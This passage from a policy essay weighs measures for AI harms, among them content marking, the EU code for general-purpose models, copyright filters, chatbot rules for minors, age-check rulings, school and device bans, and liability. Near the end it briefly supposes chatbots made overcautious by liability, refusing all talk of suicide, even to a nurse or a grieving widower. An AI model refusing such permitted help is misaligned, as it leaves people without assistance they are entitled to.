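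Marking restricts users' freedom of expression only slightly, because a hidden mark doesn't change how the picture looks. California's election deepfake law, by contrast, would have forced Christopher Kohls to fill his whole video with a label. Marking is a greater threat to privacy, because if a mark also identified the user's account, a government could use it to trace a cartoonist who had mocked the president. Article 50(2) requires only that software can detect the output as artificial, and regulators should not require more than that.

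American companies can also object that a duty to disclose forces them to speak. In *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), a case about a lawyer's advertisements, the Supreme Court let states require businesses to disclose purely factual and uncontroversial information about their services. xAI has challenged a California law that makes AI developers publish summaries of their training data. A judge refused to block the law in March 2026, finding that the company relied on "generalizations and hypotheticals" (Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026)). The case has since gone to a federal appeals court, where the Knight Institute, a free-speech organisation at Columbia University, argued in a July brief that the public needs more openness about these systems (Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026)).

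It is too early to tell whether marking reduces deception, since the older systems only had to start complying this week. No common benchmarks exist yet, so providers will at first test their marks by their own methods.

### Duties on the makers of general-purpose models

Risk management means looking for harm before it happens, and the AI Act requires it of the makers of general-purpose models, the base models that can do many different tasks. They must all document how the model works, inform the firms that build on it, publish a summary of the training data and have a copyright policy, although makers of open-weight models are exempt from some of the paperwork. The makers of the most powerful models must also test them for serious dangers, reduce those dangers, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training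 took more than 10²⁵ calculations.

A second code of practice, published in July 2025, explains how to comply. Its chapters on transparency and copyright are relevant to every provider of a general-purpose model, but its safety and security chapter applies only to a few, according to William Fry's *EU Publishes Final Draft of General Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). Signatories to the safety chapter must always examine four risks: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of human control over the model.

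A duty to test models before launch is best suited to preventing irreversible harm that one skilled person could cause. Finding a weakness before launch is much better than fining a company after its model has helped someone shut down a hospital's computers. Testing also restricts users very little, unless the provider responds by refusing too many requests.

The weakness of this approach is that providers largely assess their own compliance. X, for example, left Grok out of its annual risk reports. The code is also voluntary. In 2025, xAI signed only the safety chapter and Meta refused to sign at all. Both companies must still comply with the Act, but the authorities have to check whether their alternative ways of complying are adequate.

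### The objection to output filters

The code's copyright chapter led to a dispute about free expression. The second draft asked providers to make their best efforts to prevent "overfitting", which happens when a model learns its training data too closely and may repeat parts of it. The aim was to stop AI tools from producing copies "identical or recognizably similar" to protected works.

De Cock (2025), a lobbyist for technology companies and non-profit groups, argued in *From Upload to Output Filters* that providers could read this as a demand to filter everything a model produces. She reasoned that a filter on YouTube checks what people are about to publish, whereas a chatbot's answer normally goes to one person, who may never show it to anyone. If the user does publish it, copyright law already applies.

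She also objected that a filter can't recognise parody or criticism, because it acts before the user has done anything with the text. A student who asks for a mocking version of a famous poem might get a refusal even though the parody would be lawful. She warned that the wording "recognizably similar" would go beyond existing copyright law and might even stop people from imitating an artist's style. She wanted the drafters to delete the measure and explicitly reject output filters.

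The *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) focused on systems that "repeatedly" generate infringing output. According to COMMUNIA (2025), an association that campaigns for the public domain, the drafters then removed a measure aimed at "memorisation" because the word has no legal definition. In the final version, signatories promise "appropriate and proportionate technical safeguards" to prevent their models from reproducing protected training content in ways that infringe copyright.

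That answers part of De Cock's objection. Similarity alone is no longer enough, so the code doesn't forbid imitating someone's style. Providers also need not block a lawful parody, because it doesn't infringe copyright. But the final version drops the word "repeatedly", and it doesn't rule out filters, which remain an obvious way to keep the promise.

The GPAI Code also gives users no remedy when a filter wrongly blocks their request. Signatories must let copyright owners complain, as Slaughter and May's *Mining the copyright chapter of the GPAI Code* explains, but a student whose parody is refused has no equivalent right. A complaints procedure like the one for the EU's upload filters would give users that right at little cost.

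De Cock's point about private output is strongest for copyright, because an unpublished copy usually does the owner little harm. It is much weaker for sexual images of children, which are unlawful even if nobody shares them.

### Companion chatbots and minors

A companion chatbot plays a friend, partner or fictional character and may remember earlier conversations. Some teenagers have become very attached to these chatbots, including Sewell Setzer in the Florida case against Character Technologies. A provider can reduce the danger by changing how the chatbot behaves towards minors, without changing the service for adults.

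California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, places duties on operators of companion chatbots. They must have a procedure for responding to users who talk about suicide, including referring them to a crisis line. If an operator knows that a user is a minor, the chatbot must remind the user at least every three hours to take a break and that it isn't human. The operator must also take reasonable measures to prevent the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images for that user. People injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

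Colorado's Chatbot Safety Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also requires operators to estimate users' ages. They must protect teenagers from sexually explicit content and simulated emotional dependence, and may not present a chatbot's answers as equivalent to those of a licensed professional. According to the Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*, they must report on their safeguards every year. These reports may eventually provide the evidence that this subject lacks.

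The GUARD Act, a federal bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in October 2025, would go much further. It would ban companies from offering AI companions to minors and require chatbot providers to verify every user's age. Its definition of a companion covers chatbots designed to encourage simulated friendship or emotional interaction. A court would have to decide whether that includes a general assistant that asks a child about his day.

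Each step up this scale burdens users more. A reminder every three hours is a small nuisance. An age check also affects adults, because the provider can't identify the children without checking everyone. A man who wants to talk anonymously about his drinking may give up if he first has to upload his passport. A database of passports is also an attractive target for thieves. If the provider instead estimates ages from faces or conversations, it will treat some adults as children and some children as adults.

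Little is known about whether these laws prevent harm, but a weak age check clearly achieves little. In February 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered the maker of the companion app Replika to stop processing Italians' data, partly because the app did nothing to keep children out. The company added an age check, but the authority found the check inadequate when it fined the company €5 million in 2025.

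### Age checks in American courts

In *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025), the US Supreme Court upheld a Texas law that requires commercial websites to check visitors' ages if more than a third of their content is sexual material harmful to minors. Adults have a right to see much of this material, but the majority held that they have no right to avoid proving their age. It treated the burden on adults as incidental and applied intermediate scrutiny. The three dissenting justices would have applied strict scrutiny, although Justice Elena Kagan thought the law might pass that test too.

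The ruling would help a state that required age checks for an app selling erotic role play. It offers less support for checks on a general chatbot, because most of what people ask a chatbot for is material that children have a right to read. In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the Supreme Court struck down California's ban on selling violent video games to minors. Children have First Amendment rights too, and the state could restrict their access to pornography but not to violent stories.

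A Texas law on app stores tests how far the newer ruling extends. It requires stores to verify users' ages and obtain a parent's consent before a minor downloads an app or makes an in-app purchase. The law covers chatbot apps, although teenagers can still reach many chatbots through a browser. Judge Robert Pitman applied strict scrutiny and blocked the law in December 2025. He compared it to requiring every bookshop to check customers' ages at the door and get a parent's permission before a child could enter.

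On 4 June 2026 a federal appeals court, the Fifth Circuit, suspended Pitman's injunctions. In *Students Engaged in Advancing Texas v. Paxton* (2026), the court reasoned that an app listing proposes a commercial transaction even when the app is free, because users provide their data in exchange. It concluded that the law restricts commercial speech at most and is therefore subject to intermediate scrutiny. The court thought the law would probably pass, since Texas has a substantial interest in children's safety and privacy. It also faulted Pitman for not comparing the law's lawful and unlawful applications, as *Moody* requires, and for blocking enforcement against everyone instead of only against those who had sued.

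The judges are right that ordinary regulation still applies to the sale of products that contain speech. A bookshop, for example, has to pay tax and honour refunds. But a rule that stops a 16-year-old from downloading a newspaper's app until her mother agrees restricts what she can read, even if the download is called a transaction. Pitman's comparison seems closer to what the law does.

The order lets Texas enforce the law during the appeal but does not finally decide whether the law is constitutional. One of the three judges, Catharina Haynes, agreed only with the sentence that granted the stay. Other states can cite the reasoning, but they would be unwise to treat it as settled, especially if they want to restrict a chatbot's answers rather than its sale.

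### Schools and government offices

In September 2026 the two largest American school districts restricted students' use of generative AI. New York City banned it in elementary and middle schools, and Los Angeles announced a moratorium for all students, Education Week reported.

A school can justify such a limit more easily than a government can justify one for the general public. Teachers set essays so that pupils learn to organise an argument, and pupils don't practise this if a chatbot writes the essay for them. A school's limit also covers only the part of the day when it supervises children. A pupil who can't use a chatbot in a history lesson can still ask it the same questions at home, so she loses much less than someone whose government has blocked the service.

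American law follows much the same reasoning. In *Tinker v. Des Moines* (1969), the Supreme Court protected pupils who wore black armbands to protest against the Vietnam War, because they had not disrupted the school's work. In *Mahanoy Area School District v. B.L.* (2021), it held that a school had wrongly punished a cheerleader for a vulgar message she sent from a shop at the weekend. A school could therefore forbid AI in class and for homework, but it would struggle to justify punishing a pupil who used a chatbot on Saturday to write a letter to the mayor.

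Even in class, a blanket rule can be too broad. A pupil with dyslexia may need software that reads a page aloud or turns his speech into text, and he has a right to reasonable support, so the school should exempt him. Older pupils may also need to learn how to use the tools. The rule will have little effect on homework if pupils can use a chatbot at home. A supervised exam is a more reliable way to find out what they can do.

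Bans on using AI tools on government devices have a different justification. A tax official who pastes a citizen's file into a chatbot gives a company information that the citizen had to give the state. The government has a duty to protect that information and, like any employer, can choose the software its staff use. Several governments barred DeepSeek from official devices in early 2025, and Sweden's rule for government staff has a similar purpose.

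Pitman, the judge who blocked the Texas app-store law, upheld a ban of this kind in 2023. Texas had removed TikTok from state devices and networks, including those of public universities, and researchers who studied the app objected to the ban. He ruled that the state may reasonably limit the use of its own equipment if it does not discriminate between viewpoints, and noted that the researchers could use TikTok on their own phones. The setting matters a great deal, since he accepted a complete ban on one app on state devices and networks but rejected an age check for the whole public.

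The justification weakens when other people depend on the government's equipment. Someone without a computer may use a chatbot at a public library to prepare a job application. If the city blocks chatbots there, she loses her only practical way to use one. The need to protect city files doesn't justify the block if the library's public computers hold none of them.

Device bans probably prevent careless leaks from official laptops, but an employee can still photograph a document with her own phone. An approved tool that keeps data inside the government's systems removes much of the temptation to do so.

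### Liability for images and injuries

Criminal law can punish people who make or share unlawful images without restricting anyone else. The federal TAKE IT DOWN Act (2025) makes it a crime to knowingly publish an intimate image of someone without consent, including a realistic AI fake. The maximum penalty is two years in prison if the victim is an adult and three if the victim is a child. In England and Wales, a 2025 statute goes further by making it a crime to create such an image of an adult or ask someone else to create one.

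These offences restrict lawful expression very little, because prosecutors must prove what the defendant did and a court can consider the circumstances. They are less useful when nobody can identify the culprit, which Minnesota says is common. Even a successful prosecution doesn't remove the copies.

Since 19 May 2026, a separate duty in the TAKE IT DOWN Act has required platforms to remove an intimate image within 48 hours of a valid request from the victim and to make reasonable efforts to find identical copies. The duty applies mainly to services where users post content, so it would cover a fake nude on X but probably not one that a user made in a standalone chatbot app and kept on his phone.

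A duty to remove pictures can also lead platforms to take down lawful ones. The Act protects a platform that does this in good faith, but it gives the person who posted the picture no right to reply. Someone who disliked a newspaper's photograph of a topless protest could report it, and the platform would have little reason to defend the newspaper. Legislators could let the person who posted a picture contest its removal afterwards, while keeping the 48-hour deadline so that victims still get quick protection.

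Damages claims put pressure on providers. Megan Garcia's case settled in January 2026, and xAI faces a class action over child sexual abuse material that people made with Grok, according to Stan (2026), in *xAI sues Minnesota over the first US ‘nudify’ ban*. In the EU, a new product liability directive treats software as a product. For products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, an injured person will have to prove that the software was defective and caused the injury, but not that the company was careless. The directive covers medically recognised psychological harm as well as physical injury.

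Suing the company works best when a particular person has been seriously injured, because a court can examine what the chatbot said and what the company knew. It also compensates the victim, which a ban does not. But lawsuits take years and cannot make up for a death, and a small firm abroad may never pay.

Liability can also make providers too cautious. A company that might owe millions over one conversation about suicide may stop its chatbot from discussing the subject at all. The chatbot would then refuse to help a nurse preparing for a shift or a widower trying to understand his wife's death, just as it would refuse a child in danger. A rule that protects companies that followed a sound crisis procedure would reduce this pressure, provided a company still had to pay when it ignored its own procedure.

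### xAI's challenge to Colorado's law

A government can face free-speech claims even if it doesn't ban an AI tool. In 2024 Colorado passed the first comprehensive state law on AI in the United States, which would have left Grok available there. The law covered AI that helps to decide who gets a job, loan, home or place at a school. Developers had to take reasonable care to prevent "algorithmic discrimination" and disclose the risks, and firms that used these systems had to assess their impact.

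xAI sued on 9 April 2026. In its *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), the company argued that the law would force it to change what Grok says. Colorado's definition of discrimination exempted uses of AI meant to increase diversity or redress past discrimination. xAI said the state was therefore forbidding views it disliked and compelling the company to adopt the state's own. It also complained that the law was vague and regulated business outside Colorado, with penalties of $20,000 per violation. The US Justice Department joined the case on xAI's side, its first lawsuit against a state AI law.

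The argument has some force when applied to a general chatbot. If xAI had to retrain Grok because an employer might use it to sort CVs, the change could also affect what Grok tells a student who asks about racial inequality. But most of the law concerned decisions, which governments have regulated for decades. A landlord can't defend refusing to let a flat to a Black family by calling it an expression of his opinion, and he shouldn't gain that defence by asking Grok to rank the applicants.

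No court has decided who is right. On 27 April a magistrate judge paused enforcement at the request of both sides, who expected legislators to change the law. Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026) explains that the state cannot punish violations that happen before the court rules on xAI's request for an injunction, or in the 14 days after that ruling.

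On 14 May Colorado replaced the law with a narrower one. According to Davis Polk's *Colorado repeals and replaces landmark AI Act* (2026), the new version drops the duty of reasonable care and the impact assessments. Instead, a bank that uses AI in refusing a loan must tell the customer how the system influenced the decision. The customer can correct inaccurate data and, where commercially reasonable, ask a person to reconsider. The law does not cover a general chatbot if nobody offers it for such decisions and its terms forbid that use.

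These changes remove most of what xAI challenged, and the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, thinks they may make some or all of xAI's claims moot (EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law*). The law firm McDermott expected xAI and the Justice Department to challenge the new law as well. That challenge would probably be harder to win, because a notice that a bank used AI is a factual disclosure about the bank's own decision, much like the disclosures in *Zauderer*.

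The new law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the pause also covers it, according to Chambers' *Artificial Intelligence 2026* (2026). xAI must request an injunction within 28 days after the attorney general adopts the final rules. Those rules were still in draft on 26 October, when the US Chamber of Commerce asked for at least twelve months to comply (Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*). The law may therefore apply to companies in January before anyone can enforce it.

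### Which measure fits which harm

For each harm, the table shows the mildest measure likely to deal with it and a fact that would justify a stricter one. Where several mild measures work together, a regulator should try combining them before restricting the whole tool.

| Harm | Mildest measure likely to work | Fact that would justify going further |
|---|---|---|
| People mistake AI pictures, voices or videos for real ones | Machine-readable marks, with visible labels on deepfakes | A provider refuses to mark its output, and fakes from its tool keep deceiving people |
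| Users make sexual images of real adults without consent | Safeguards in the tool, fast removal, and prosecution of the people who make or share the images | Independent tests show that ordinary users can still make the images |
| Users make sexual images of children | The same safeguards, with immediate reporting to the police | The output continues and the provider can't or won't switch off the function at once |
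| A provider collects or transfers personal data unlawfully | An order to stop that particular use of the data | The provider ignores the order, or can't run the service without the unlawful use |
| A companion chatbot harms minors | Crisis procedures, and limits on sexual or manipulative features for minors | Minors still come to serious harm because the provider can't tell who they are |
| Pupils let a chatbot do their learning for them | Rules for particular lessons, homework and exams | Evidence that pupils still learn less despite those rules |
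| Officials leak confidential files | An approved tool, and a ban on others on government devices | Leaks continue through contractors or private devices used for official work |
| AI contributes to unfair decisions about jobs or loans | Notice, correction of data and review by a person | Tests show that the system still disadvantages the same group after human review |
| A model reproduces copyrighted works | Safeguards against copying, with complaint procedures for owners and users | Ordinary requests still produce long copies, and the provider doesn't fix the fault |
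| A model helps people carry out cyberattacks | Testing before release, filters and incident reports | The model gives attackers an ability they can't get elsewhere, and its safeguards fail |
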